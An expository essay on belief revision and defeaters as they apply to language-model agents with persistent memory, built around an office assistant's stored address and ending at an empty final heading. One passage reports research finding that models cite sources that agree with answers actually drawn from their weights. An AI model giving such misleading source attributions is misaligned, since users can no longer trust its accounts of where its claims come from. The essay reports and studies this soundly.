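# Belief revision and defeater tracking in learned agents

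## What must an agent decide about the beliefs and plans it has stored?

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it gets new information. Philosophers have worked on parts of this problem since Aristotle, and computer scientists took it up in the 1960s, when they began to write programs that had to reason about a changing world. The agent may be a person, a program that follows rules an engineer wrote, or a learned agent, whose beliefs and habits come largely from training rather than from rules its designers can read. Assistants built on large language models are learned agents, and they now carry conclusions from one session to the next, sometimes for years.

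An agent needs a policy for when to rely on a stored conclusion, when to check it, and what else to change if it fails. It cannot work everything out again before each act, but if it never checks its stored conclusions, it will keep using the mistaken ones and base new conclusions on them.

The running example is an office assistant, a language model with access to a mailbox and a courier service. It reads in an email that a client's office is on Mill Street and stores the address. A week later it has a contract to deliver, so it looks up the address and plans a courier delivery to Mill Street.

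### The price of checking and the price of not checking

Before it books the courier, the assistant could reread the whole mailbox. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, compared this kind of rereading with using saved notes. They asked models questions about long conversations and supplied either the complete history or a short set of notes plus a few passages fetched for the question. On one benchmark, with ten conversations and 1,986 questions, a DeepSeek model took in 32,040 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question with the full history and 2,167 with the notes. It also scored slightly better with the notes, 0.552 against 0.535. Writing the notes added only about 158 tokens per question, because many questions shared each set. On a second benchmark, every history came with a single question, and the notes saved no tokens (115,743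 with notes, 113,708 without). Storing a conclusion saves tokens when the agent will need it again, as it will a client's address.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers checks that are slow or metered, such as security scans, compliance reviews and laboratory tests. An agent that repeats every one of them gets little from having a memory. But if it relies on its records, it may act on a result that is no longer supported. In one simulated history, an assistant checks a software library and records that it passed. The library uses a model signed with a cryptographic key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing a security advisory that revokes the key. When the user asks the assistant to publish the library six sessions after that, it finds its record of the pass and publishes the library.

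Every record in that memory was true when the assistant wrote it. Across the simulations, an agent that stored only separate facts in this way published 62% of the objects that failed because of something further up the chain. Checking everything would have prevented this but required the most checks. When the memory also recorded what each verdict depended on, the agent published 0.3% of those objects and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. That result held only where users stated the dependencies alongside the verdicts, which real users may not do.

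Correcting a wrong fact does not remove the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a supply-chain assistant 24 facts, six of them wrong, let it draw and store conclusions, and later corrected the wrong facts. The assistant answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly with an outdated conclusion still in memory, and 99.6% once the researchers removed that conclusion. The longer they waited to correct a fact, the more conclusions the assistant drew from it. However, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards, so recomputing all of them would have been mostly unnecessary.

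### Beliefs, plans and defeaters

A belief here is anything the agent takes to be true and is ready to act on. This definition applies whether or not a language model has an inner life. A stored belief is one the agent formed earlier and still uses.

A plan is a course of action the agent has chosen in advance, and it depends on more beliefs than anyone would write down. The courier booking assumes that the address is right, that the office will be open on the day, and that the courier's van will start. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met this problem in 1969 when they tried to describe actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts that they needed to presume that any condition stays as it is unless some event changes it, and that an action will succeed once a short list of prerequisites holds. Without such presumptions, an agent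 could not finish a plan.

A belief is justified when the agent holds it on good enough grounds, such as evidence or a reliable way of finding out. A justified belief can still be false, and a lucky guess can be true without being justified. New evidence can reduce the support for a belief, and information that does this is called a defeater. Rebutting defeaters are reasons to think the belief is false, while undercutting defeaters only break the connection between the belief and its grounds.

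The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes defeaters within the agent's own perspective from facts outside it. If the client moved yesterday and told nobody, the assistant's belief about Mill Street is false, but the assistant is still justified in holding it. Only information that has reached the agent can remove that justification. For a learned agent, it can be unclear whether information has reached it, because a message may be unread in its mailbox or stored in memory that it doesn't retrieve.

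To presume something is to proceed as if it were true while being ready to withdraw it. In *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*, Engel (2021) gives the example of someone who seems to remember that he last met Paul at a conference in Venice, presumes that it was Venice, and then checks. Engel also discusses a rule that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit formulated in 1983. Under this rule, a person given a certain fact should proceed as if a further claim were true, unless or until there is sufficient reason to believe that the claim is false. Applied to stored beliefs, the fact would be that the agent has the belief on record, and the claim would be the content of the belief.

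The rule as worded is a little too narrow for that job. It makes an exception only for reasons to think the belief false, and learning that an email came from a careless sender doesn't show that what it says is false. In 1986 the philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a broader default, that a person may go on accepting something as long as there is no special reason to stop (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doxastic Conservatism*). Here, "presumptive justification" means that an agent may keep a stored belief and act on it unless it has a specific reason not to, which can be a reason to distrust the belief's grounds.

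Harman's default belongs to the coherence side of an older division between foundations and coherence theories of belief. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, by the computer scientist Jon Doyle (1992), defines both. On the foundations theory, an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence theory, the agent should keep a belief as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs, regardless of where it came from.

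### Where a language-model agent keeps its beliefs

How much this division matters in practice depends on which of its reasons the agent still has, and that varies with where its beliefs and plans are stored. *Memory for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, cites a classification that includes contextual memory (the context window), external memory (written records outside the model) and parametric memory (the model's weights).

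The context window is the text a model can process at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far, search results and its own earlier output. The reasons for a belief are best preserved here. While the email about Mill Street is still in the window, the assistant can reread it, see who sent it and notice if the sender hedged.

But the window fills up, and models recall its contents less accurately as it does. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide that Anthropic publishes for developers, describes two ways of making room, which differ in what happens to the reasons for a belief. The first is to clear old tool results. The software replaces the text of the email with a short placeholder but keeps the entry showing that the assistant opened it, so the assistant can open it again. The second is compaction, which replaces the whole transcript with a summary. A summary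 that reads "client's office: Mill Street" keeps the belief but loses the email. *Context engineering* warns that aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only shows later, and the sender of an email is one such detail.

A larger context window would postpone the loss, but each step would require more computation. It would also carry nothing over to the next session, as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

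External memory consists of records that the agent, or software around it, writes to a file or database and reads back later. In principle, this is the best place to keep the reasons for a belief or plan. *Learning to Remember*, a survey by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), rates external stores strongest on provenance (the record of where something came from) and on logs of deletions. But many are designed to store only conclusions, without the reasons for them.

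According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, and deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory that came from it. A user who deletes the conversation about Mill Street may therefore leave the address in memory without the conversation it came from. ChatGPT can list sources under a reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may omit some of what shaped the response.

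In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a newer version of its memory system, which works in the background and builds a running picture from many conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives as one motive that saved memories tend to become wrong over time. The new process can update a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went. This helps with facts that expire on a known date, but it helps less with tracing where a belief came from, because a sentence distilled from thirty chats has no single source.

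The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If the client is a well-known firm, the assistant may know its address from training data without needing an email. The weights keep almost no record of the reasons for such a belief. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that recall arises from patterns spread across the network, so no single number holds a given fact. Outsiders who have the training documents also struggle to find the one that supplied an answer, and *DataDignity* (2026) reports that tests on clean text make such tracing look considerably easier than it is. Developers can build in a record during training. In *DebugLM* (2026), they attach source tags to the training data, and the model can later report which source a behaviour came from. They cannot add these tags once training is over.

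A model asked where it got the address can give a plausible answer without any record of the source. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave models passages to answer from, then replaced a fact in the passages with a false one and asked again, to see whether the answer depended on the text. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could carry a citation came from the models' weights. When a model answered from its weights, it picked a citation that agreed with what it had already produced. An assistant could likewise cite the Mill Street email, which does contain the address, when the address came from training.

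*Context or Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model might arrive at a statement about the source of its answer. It might reread the document, compare the answer with what its weights hold, or draw on internal state left over from producing the answer. Only the third would resemble a memory of its reasons.

### Three things that can happen to the Mill Street belief

Suppose first that the assistant receives a message that the client's office has moved, which is a reason to think the stored address is now false. The assistant should check whether the message is credible, since someone who wanted to intercept the contract might send one like it. If it is credible, the assistant should replace the address and redo the plan, including the price and arrival time it worked out for the old route. The email need not have been mistaken, since the office may well have been on Mill Street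 when the client wrote it, and last year's invoices are still correctly addressed. Keeping the old address on record with an end date is therefore more useful than deleting it.

Suppose instead that no such message arrives, but the assistant learns that the email came from an unreliable source, say a directory service that makes up addresses when it has none. The office may still be on Mill Street, so the assistant should not conclude that it is elsewhere, and it has no new address to substitute. It has lost its reason for the belief and should look for another. Under the foundations rule, as Doyle states it, an agent keeps a belief that has lost one justification as long as an independent one remains, and gives it up when the last one goes. The assistant can send the courier if a signed contract also names Mill Street, but if nothing else supports the address, it should hold the delivery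 and ask the client. It should also recheck whatever else it took from the same email, such as a phone number or contact name.

In the last case, the assistant has received no new information, but it finds "Mill Street" in its notes and cannot tell how it got there. Perhaps a summary dropped the email. The two classical theories disagree about what it should do. A strict foundations theorist would require the assistant to find a reason to believe the address or drop it. Under presumptive justification, it may send the courier, because forgetting a source is not evidence that the source was bad. It may still choose to check if a phone call is easy and a misdelivered contract would cause serious problems, but the stakes would be its reason for checking, since it has no defeater.

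The cases also interact. Suppose the assistant has lost its record of the source and then learns that the directory service is unreliable. A message about an office move would still have led it to question its belief about Mill Street, because the message mentions the office. But the news about the directory mentions only the directory, and nothing in the notes links that to Mill Street, so the assistant has a defeater but can't tell which belief it defeats.

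The revoked key in the experiments by Wang and colleagues followed the same pattern, since the advisory named the key and the request named the library. The agent decided 657 cases from memory alone when the retrieved records held nothing about the thing that had failed, and in 645 of them it published an object that no longer passed. It had been shown no reason to doubt its own record in any of those cases, so an agent that followed the presumption exactly would have done the same.

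## Why keep a belief whose reasons have been forgotten?

An assistant may find the address "Mill Street" in its notes with no record of where it came from. Most people are in the same position with most of what they know. Few could say how they learned that Napoleon made himself emperor, or that the local pharmacy closes at six.

The best-known defence of keeping such beliefs is Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986), which builds on a principle of conservatism from his *Logic and Reasoning* (1984). Under this principle, people should not change their view without a positive reason, and when they have one they should change as little as they can, other things being equal.

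In *Change in View*, Harman compares two rules for giving up a belief. Under positive undermining, people should stop believing something whenever they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. Under negative undermining, they should stop whenever they do not associate the belief with an adequate justification, which may lie in other beliefs or in the belief itself. Harman accepts the first rule and rejects the second, which he regards as the rule of the foundations theory.

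If the assistant remembers that its only source for Mill Street was the directory that invents addresses, both rules require it to drop the address. If it has no record of a source, it would drop the address under negative undermining but keep it under positive undermining. Harman also wants people to keep their beliefs coherent, so evidence that the address is false, such as a message about an office move, would give the assistant a reason to revise it even if it had no opinion about its original grounds.

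### What it costs to remember reasons

Harman objects that nobody could follow negative undermining. As Feldman (1989) summarises the argument in a review of Harman's book, people generally can't remember their justifications, and they shouldn't try, because that would clutter their minds with information they don't need. Under negative undermining, they would therefore have to abandon most of their beliefs. To avoid that, they would have to retain "an incredible number of mostly perceptual original premises" (Harman, quoted in Millgram 1991, *Harman's Hardness Arguments*). Someone who knows when the pharmacy closes would need to remember seeing the sign on its door and how they got from that to the belief, and do the same for thousands of other facts.

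Millgram replies that this task is hard only in practice, and that a larger memory would solve it. A computer can easily store the reasons for its conclusions. When it deletes a belief, it follows the stored links to the beliefs it supported and deletes any of those beliefs without independent support.

Harman's own alternative, the coherence theory, may be harder. It requires an agent to compare the coherence of its whole set of beliefs before and after a proposed change. Millgram pictures the beliefs as points in a network, joined by links of support that each have some chance of failing. Computer scientists call the problem of working out how strongly one belief supports another through every possible path "network reliability", and they know no fast general method for solving it. A bigger computer would not help much, because the work can grow exponentially with the number of beliefs.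 The claim that Harman's alternative is harder is provisional, since he never defines coherence precisely and an approximation might be good enough.

The argument that reasons are too burdensome to track is strong for people, who cannot help forgetting. It is much weaker for an assistant that writes notes to a database and could add a line about where each one came from. It is also strong for beliefs in a model's weights, which usually come with no record of reasons to keep. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors later made a similar argument, which Doyle disputed.

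Harman also relies on a norm he calls clutter avoidance. In *Logic and Reasoning* he uses it to explain why people shouldn't try to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone who can add implicitly believes that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, but storing every such sum as an explicit belief would waste time and memory.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a norm for belief or just practical advice. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) examines a strict version from Jane Friedman. She calls a proposition junk for someone if settling whether it is true would serve none of their interests, and her principle forbids believing junk. If that is right, good evidence is never enough by itself to make a belief permissible.

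Balcerak Jackson and colleagues answer with an example. Someone has excellent evidence that it will rain, and equally good evidence that if it rains their neighbour will take an umbrella to work. They idly wonder whether the neighbour will take one. They have no interest in the answer, but it is obvious, and it seems absurd to criticise them for accepting it. A defender could say that asking a question gives a person an interest in it, but then the principle would forbid almost nothing, because anyone could make a useless belief permissible by wondering about it.

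Friedman has a more persuasive case, in which someone has to count the windows of the Chrysler Building in a limited time and shouldn't form beliefs about the people leaving Grand Central Station. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues suggest that the person would make the mistake before forming any such beliefs, by looking away and taking up another question. They think that a norm against clutter, if there is one, governs which questions to ask.

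That conclusion weakens Harman's argument less than it might seem to. The umbrella case concerns forming a belief whose grounds are already in view, while his objection to negative undermining concerns storing the grounds for years. His argument also requires only that people have no duty to store them, not that they be forbidden to.

### What people believe after a debriefing

Harman's case also draws on experiments in which people kept beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. In the two experiments in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates tried to tell authentic suicide notes from fakes. The researchers told them that they had done well or badly, and later explained that these results had been fixed in advance, at random. The participants understood and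 accepted the explanation, but those who had been told they did well still rated their ability more highly and expected to do better in future than those who had been told they did badly. Observers who had watched the whole session, including the explanation, also kept their first impressions.

A possible explanation is that people are touchy about their own abilities, so Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, chose a subject in which their participants had little personal stake. They gave Stanford undergraduates case studies of a successful firefighter and a failed one. Each included the man's answers to five questions that offered a risky and a cautious option. For half the students the successful firefighter was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. The students all wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found between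 risk-taking and success. Two-thirds then learned that the researchers had invented the evidence, that other students had seen evidence for the opposite relationship, and that the researchers didn't know which was true.

The researchers then asked everyone for their personal beliefs. One measure was how many percentage points more often they thought good firefighters would choose the risky option than bad ones on new questions. Ten other students answered without having seen any evidence about success.

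| Case studies | No debriefing | After debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taker succeeded | 41.8 | 31.7 |
| Cautious man succeeded | −10.9 | −5.5 |
| No evidence given | 19.4 | – |

Two invented firefighters had pushed the groups 52.7 points apart, and a complete retraction left them 37.2 points apart.

Anderson and colleagues read this as an error. They point out that it is usually hard to say how far a belief should move when someone attacks it, but that it should clearly return to where it started when all the evidence turns out to be fictitious. On the other reading, the students were reasonably saving effort. People do not track what each belief rests on, so someone who hears that a piece of evidence was false may not realise that it was their only reason. Under positive undermining, they are then allowed to keep the belief.

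The economy reading fits a belief someone picked up years ago better than it fits the beliefs of these students, who had read the case studies and written about them in the same session. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that perseverance after a debriefing is irrational by Harman's own standard. The researchers had told the students that their grounds were no good, which is the situation positive undermining covers.

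However, the students may still have had a reason for their belief. A student who has explained why bold people make good firefighters still has that explanation after the case studies are gone, and it may still sound plausible. Anderson and colleagues compare this to a scientist who works out why early humans would have settled in a region and still thinks it likely that they did after the fossils prove worthless. In a second experiment, they varied whether participants wrote an explanation, and the results suggested that writing one helped the belief persist. But such an explanation is weak support, since students in the other group were just as able to explain the opposite.

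Ross and colleagues also tried a longer debriefing that described the perseverance effect itself, which generally removed the participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves. This suggests that participants had accepted the defeater in the ordinary debriefing but had not fully applied it. The experiments are therefore poor evidence for choosing between Harman's two rules, because under both rules a participant who knew where the belief came from should have given it up.

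### Keeping, preferring and gaining justification

Philosophers use "conservatism" for several claims of different strengths. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Harman's default, which underlies presumptive justification, "perseverance conservatism."

Differential conservatism, which Lawrence Sklar defended in 1975, allows people to keep a hypothesis after they discover an incompatible one that the evidence supports equally well. Suppose the assistant read a smudged label as "Mill Street" and later notices that "Hill Street" fits the smudge just as well. Sklar would let it keep its first reading. The worry is that overlooking Hill Street suggests the assistant read the label carelessly, and each further reading that fits would add to the suspicion. Sklar's defenders answer that evidence very often fits more than one hypothesis, so anyone who suspended judgement each time would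 end up with few opinions. That may be true, but it shows that suspending judgement is inconvenient, not that Mill Street is more likely to be correct.

Generation conservatism is the stronger view that holding a belief gives it some justification. Roderick Chisholm gave the standard statement in 1980, and Ted Poston has defended a version more recently. According to Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, a discussion of his 2014 book, Poston makes it part of a coherence theory. Coherence can pass support from one belief to another, but critics ask where that support comes from. Poston answers that believing something already gives it a little.

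The difference matters for an agent that rereads its own notes. Under perseverance conservatism, the agent may keep using the address. If it instead counted the note as new support each time it looked, it could become certain of Mill Street without hearing from the client again.

### Can a belief be evidence for itself?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a simple argument against generation conservatism from the philosopher David Christensen. Someone flips a coin, it lands out of sight, and they decide to believe that it came up tails. It is hard to accept that the decision gave them any justification. Poston restricts his principle to cases where a person has no evidence either way, but the coin is such a case, so he would have to allow someone to assert, "The coin landed tails, but I have no evidence that it did."

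Harman's weaker view faces a version of the same problem. A gambler sees a run of heads, concludes that tails is due, and remembers the reasoning without seeing anything wrong with it. The gambler had no good reason to form the belief. But because the gambler does not believe that the reasoning was bad, positive undermining does not apply, and the belief seems to have become acceptable just because the gambler adopted it.

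McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, responds by widening what counts against a belief. The gambler could see that the reasoning is bad by applying ordinary thought to what they already have in mind, and McGrath proposes that this defeats the belief even if the gambler never does the thinking. The proposal is limited to ordinary thought because almost everyone's beliefs contain the materials for some devastating objection. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, accepted an axiom that Bertrand Russell later showed to be contradictory. Frege could have derived the contradiction from what he already believed, but finding it took brilliance, so McGrath counts him as rational until Russell presented it. The proposal would also handle the coin case, since the believer remembers not having looked.

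McGrath defines ordinary thought by what properly functioning human minds do easily. This definition has no clear equivalent for a language model, which may find a subtle proof but miss a simple conflict between two of its notes.

A belief can also legitimately count as evidence for itself. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, imagines someone who learned from an eminent biologist that frogs have three livers and has since forgotten the conversation. If this person generally forms beliefs about animal anatomy on good evidence, then having the belief is a sign that they once had good evidence for it, and so is some evidence that it is true.

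Feldman offers an alternative to Harman in which a new justification can replace the forgotten one. He had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but his belief was still justified because he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him lately. He contrasts this with someone who believes it will be sunny for next Sunday's picnic but has no forecast and no reason to trust their memory on the subject. Harman would let them keep the belief as long as they didn't think their reasons for it were bad, but Feldman thinks it is unjustified.

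McGrath objects that this asks too much. Young children can reasonably rely on memory before they can form any opinion about how good it is. Adults, too, are often surer of a remembered fact than their other evidence would warrant. McGrath is more confident that there were three Punic Wars than that it will rain later in the week, although he has just seen the forecast and can hardly say anything to support his belief about the wars.

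The child is a fair counterexample if the question is who counts as rational. But Feldman's approach is more useful to an engineer deciding how far an assistant should trust its notes. The assistant's operators can measure separately how often its notes about addresses and about opening hours are right. A record of accuracy might justify relying on the addresses and checking the hours, whereas a bare presumption treats both kinds of note alike.

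### Bad beliefs with forgotten origins

Suppose a woman's six-year-old son once told her, falsely, that Hannibal fought in the Third Punic War, and she believed him although she had good reason to doubt him. Years later she still holds the belief, along with her other beliefs about Rome, but has forgotten who told her. McGrath, who gives this example, thinks it is now rational for her to keep the belief. It looks as if forgetting where she got a bad belief has made it more rational to hold.

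Preservationism, which McGrath attributes to the philosopher Tyler Burge, is one way to avoid this result. It holds that a belief kept in memory retains the standing it had when the person formed it, unless special reasons turn up later. Forgetting the evidence therefore doesn't make a good belief bad or improve the Hannibal belief. McGrath replies that the woman would then be rational to abandon the Hannibal belief and keep her belief that there were three Punic Wars, although nothing available to her distinguishes them. If she did so by luck, she could give no reason for treating them differently.

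McGrath insists that keeping the belief is the rational thing for her to do with what she has. A critic might say instead that she is merely blameless, like someone who does their best with a faulty map. McGrath concedes that the belief's history still matters to whether it is knowledge. The Hannibal belief was never knowledge, and it does not become knowledge when she forgets her son's remark.

Another alternative is evidentialism, the view that a belief is rational to the extent that the person's present evidence supports it. Evidentialists often count the feeling of remembering as evidence, but McGrath points out that people use many remembered facts without any such feeling. An evidentialist could answer that the feeling would come if they paid attention, but being ready to acquire evidence is different from having it. A man who has forgotten his childhood telephone number may also get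 that feeling when someone reads it out, and it would be odd to say that he rationally believed the number all along.

Schwarz argues against evidentialism by imagining a woman who is certain on Monday that she went to school, and who starts building an exact duplicate of herself and her surroundings. The duplicate is finished by Saturday, and her evidence then fits being the original and being the copy equally well. If she matches her beliefs to that evidence, she will become unsure whether she ever went to school. On Monday she would have paid 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she went to school, and on Saturday she would sell it back for 60. She would lose 30 cents without having learned anything she didn't expect to learn. Schwarz concludes that she should keep her earlier belief, because losing evidence for a belief is not the same as receiving evidence against it.

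Schwarz accepts that such scenarios are far-fetched and that evidentialism may give sensible answers in everyday life. The principle is still relevant to an agent whose operators clear its context every night. If the assistant has good evidence for the Mill Street address at five to midnight, it has no reason to plan on being less confident at five past, unless it doubts that it copied the address correctly. Schwarz's argument doesn't justify keeping the Hannibal belief, because it applies only to beliefs that the earlier evidence supported.

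The disagreement over Hannibal is partly about what is being assessed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hamid Vahid's proposal that a well-grounded belief stays justified after its owner forgets the grounds, and that the owner loses only the ability to show that it is justified. This separates whether the belief is justified from whether the believer has acted well. For an assistant, different parties can be responsible for each. Operators who have kept a log of where the notes came from should delete a bad note, but the assistant, which can't see the log, makes no mistake by using the note in the meantime. The presumption also doesn't excuse careless note-keeping. McGrath himself allows that someone may deserve blame for having a belief, because they were careless yesterday, but no blame for retaining it today.

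McGrath also accepts an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose someone learned about Florence Nightingale's reforms from a family friend, has forgotten the source, and now finds out that the friend is unreliable. In McGrath's view, this discovery gives them no reason to drop the belief, because they have nothing to connect it with the friend. The same would apply to the assistant that hears about the bad directory after losing its record of the source, however bad the address is.

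### The same evidence and different beliefs

Suppose two assistants read the same smudged label. One settles on Mill Street and the other on Hill Street, and both then lose the label. Under the presumption, each may keep its own address, although they started from the same evidence and at most one is right. McGrath reports Christensen's objection that conservatism is partial, and that a belief should get no special treatment just because it is one's own.

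Christensen imagines an amateur who knows a fair amount about fish and meets an expert at a party. The amateur has a device that can find a point on which they disagree and replace the amateur's belief with the expert's. It seems clear that the amateur should switch it on, and Christensen infers that the amateur's existing beliefs deserve no protection. McGrath answers that using the device is like asking the expert a question. It can be wise to ask, and to expect to be corrected, without having any reason beforehand to doubt a particular belief.

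McGrath responds to the charge of partiality by basing the presumption on an idea from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. People may presume that anyone who holds a belief formed and maintained it properly. This also explains how undercutting defeaters work against a remembered belief, since a reason to think the belief was badly formed removes the basis of the presumption. If the two assistants compare addresses, each should take the other's seriously too, and neither can settle whether Mill Street or Hill Street is correct by pointing to its own records.

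Vahid draws a further reason to presume in favour of beliefs in general from Donald Davidson's work on interpretation. Someone trying to understand a foreign speaker has to work out both what the speaker's sentences mean and what the speaker believes, and can't discover either without the other. Davidson's solution is charity, which means assuming that the speaker is right wherever that is plausible. If nobody can attribute beliefs without assuming that many of them are true, then a belief has some presumption of truth from the start. One weakness, noted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that interpreters judge what is right by their own opinions. The argument also concerns a speaker's beliefs taken together, which can be mostly true even if one of them, such as the belief about the street, is false.

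Roger White warns that if conservatism lets people treat their present view as the standard, any change of mind will look to them like a move into error, and they should avoid anyone who might persuade them. Abelard Podgorski's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, avoids this problem because it doesn't count holding a belief as a reason in its favor. It is a rule about when to reconsider a belief, which people need not do until they have some reason to, such as better evidence or a new situation in which the truth matters more. Under this rule, each of the two assistants may keep its belief without rechecking it, but neither gets any assurance that its address is correct.

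A drawback of Podgorski's view is that it can't support a belief once the agent has reopened the question and found nothing to back it. The assistant may send a greetings card to Mill Street without rechecking the address. When it has to send a signed contract, the higher stakes give it a reason to check, and if it finds only an unexplained note, the presumption no longer justifies sending the courier there. It could still rely on the note if it knew how often its notes about addresses were right.

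## What counts as a defeater, and when does it win?

An agent that presumes its stored beliefs are justified has to recognise information that ends that presumption. The philosopher John Pollock spent much of his career working out how this happens. He introduced the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters in 1970 and later built a reasoning program, OSCAR, on the resulting theory. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, credit him with bringing undercutting back into AI, where researchers had dropped a similar idea to keep their formal systems simple.

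### Reasons that can fail

A defeasible reason supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, say that such a reason creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, which justifies belief as long as there is no conflicting information. In their example, an object looks red, which is a defeasible reason to believe that it is red. Any reason to think that it is not red, such as a friend's report that she painted it white, is a rebutting defeater. Learning that red lamps are shining on it is an undercutting defeater. Red lamps can make a white object look red, so they are a reason to doubt that the object would look red only if it were red. They are no evidence that it is some other colour, because red objects also look red under red lamps.

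Most conclusions rest on several steps of this kind. The assistant reads an email and concludes that the client gave the address as Mill Street. Clients usually get their own address right, so it concludes that the office was on Mill Street at the time. Offices rarely move within a week, so it concludes that the office is still there. A message that the office has moved rebuts the last conclusion but not the others. Learning that the client's secretary copied the address from a directory of made-up addresses undercuts the step from the first conclusion to the second.

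An undercutting defeater can be logically consistent with everything the agent believes. For example, the office could still be on Mill Street even if the directory is unreliable. A program that revised its beliefs only when it found a contradiction would miss such a defeater. This is part of Pollock and Gillies's case against the AGM theory, the best-known set of formal rules for belief revision.

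Philosophers disagree about whether a defeater needs any support of its own. Jennifer Lackey argues that even an unjustified belief can defeat a justified one, because holding both is irrational. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, reply that the conflict requires a person to give up one of the beliefs, but not the well-supported one. If a brain tumour makes someone believe something that contradicts a belief they have excellent evidence for, they should drop the belief the tumour caused.

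Graham and Lyons have the better argument, but it is harder to apply to an agent that no longer has the reasons for its beliefs. Suppose the assistant finds one unexplained note that the office is on Mill Street and another that the client has left Mill Street. Under presumptive justification, the assistant may presume that either note is well founded, so the presumption supports the second note, the defeater, as much as it supports the belief that the office is on Mill Street.

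### How strong a defeater has to be

Pollock and Gillies give every perception and every reason a strength between 0 and 1. An argument is as strong as the weakest perception or reason it uses. A defeater wins against an inference if it is at least as strong as the inference's weakest part, whether that is a premise or the reason that connects the premises to the conclusion.

Suppose the assistant's reading of the email has a strength of 0.99 and its reason for trusting clients about their addresses has a strength of 0.9. The remaining step is to infer that what was true last week is still true today. In *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, Pollock lets this kind of reason weaken with time, giving it a strength of 2*d*<sup>*t*</sup> − 1, where *t* is the elapsed time and *d* is a number slightly below 1. If *t* is measured in days and *d* is 0.999, the strength is 0.99 after a week and 0.39 after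 a year.

After a week, the weakest link is the client's reliability, so the argument has a strength of 0.9. A message from an unfamiliar sender saying that the office has moved has a strength of 0.6, so it doesn't defeat the argument. After a year, the argument's strength has fallen to 0.39, so the same message defeats it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a theory of defeat can treat an old address differently from a new one without a rule about expiry dates.

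Strangely, the weakest-link rule also makes an argument with ten steps of strength 0.9 as strong as an argument with one such step, although ten independent steps that are each 90% likely to hold have only a 35% chance of all holding. Pollock denied that degrees of justification behave like probabilities. As Prakken and Horty report his argument, probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so if justification worked the same way, people would have been as justified in believing Fermat's conjecture before Andrew Wiles proved it as they were afterwards.

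When several arguments support the same conclusion, the rule counts only the strongest. If an email and a signed contract both named Mill Street, the assistant would have no more justification than the stronger of the two would give alone. Pollock (2007) later offered another way to combine evidence. In *OSCAR*, he imagines a patient whose symptoms give him a 0.6 probability of having a disease. A positive result on one test would raise this to 0.8, and on another to 0.75. The laws of probability alone don't determine the result if both tests are positive, but Pollock derives 0.889 as the value to expect without further information.

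### The patient with spotted fingers

Undercutting defeaters can also settle a conflict between two equally strong arguments. In an example from Pollock and Gillies, Boris has spots on his fingers, and 95% of people with these spots have a certain disease, which is a defeasible reason to believe that he has it. But Boris has no fever, and only 5% of people with spotted fingers and no fever have the disease, which is an equally strong reason to believe that he doesn't. If these arguments only rebutted each other, a doctor would have to suspend judgement.

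That seems wrong, because the argument that mentions the fever uses more information. Pollock and Gillies therefore add a rule. If a known fact about Boris changes the probability, that change undercuts any inference from the less specific statistic. The missing fever changes the probability from 0.95 to 0.05, so the doctor can no longer infer the disease from the spots. Nothing undercuts the other argument, so the doctor can conclude that Boris is healthy. An assistant could apply the same rule if 95% of its stored addresses were correct but only 5% of those from a particular directory were.

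The example also shows a weakness in the rule about strength. Suppose the thermometer is unreliable, and the doctor's grounds for thinking that Boris has no fever have a strength of only 0.8. Both the undercutting defeater and the rebutting argument depend on the thermometer, so neither can be stronger than 0.8, and both fail against an argument of strength 0.95. The doctor is then exactly as confident that Boris has the disease as if nobody had taken his temperature.

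Pollock later rejected this version of the rule. From 2002 he explored the idea that a weaker defeater reduces the justification of a stronger argument without removing it, although Prakken and Horty note that he was not sure he had found the right formula. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn objected more generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Pollock tested his rules against intuitions about what a reasonable person would believe in particular cases and had no independent standard for deciding which rules were correct. An assistant's operators have at least a partial substitute for such a standard, since they can measure how often each rule leads the assistant to a correct address.

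### Ties, reinstatement and loops

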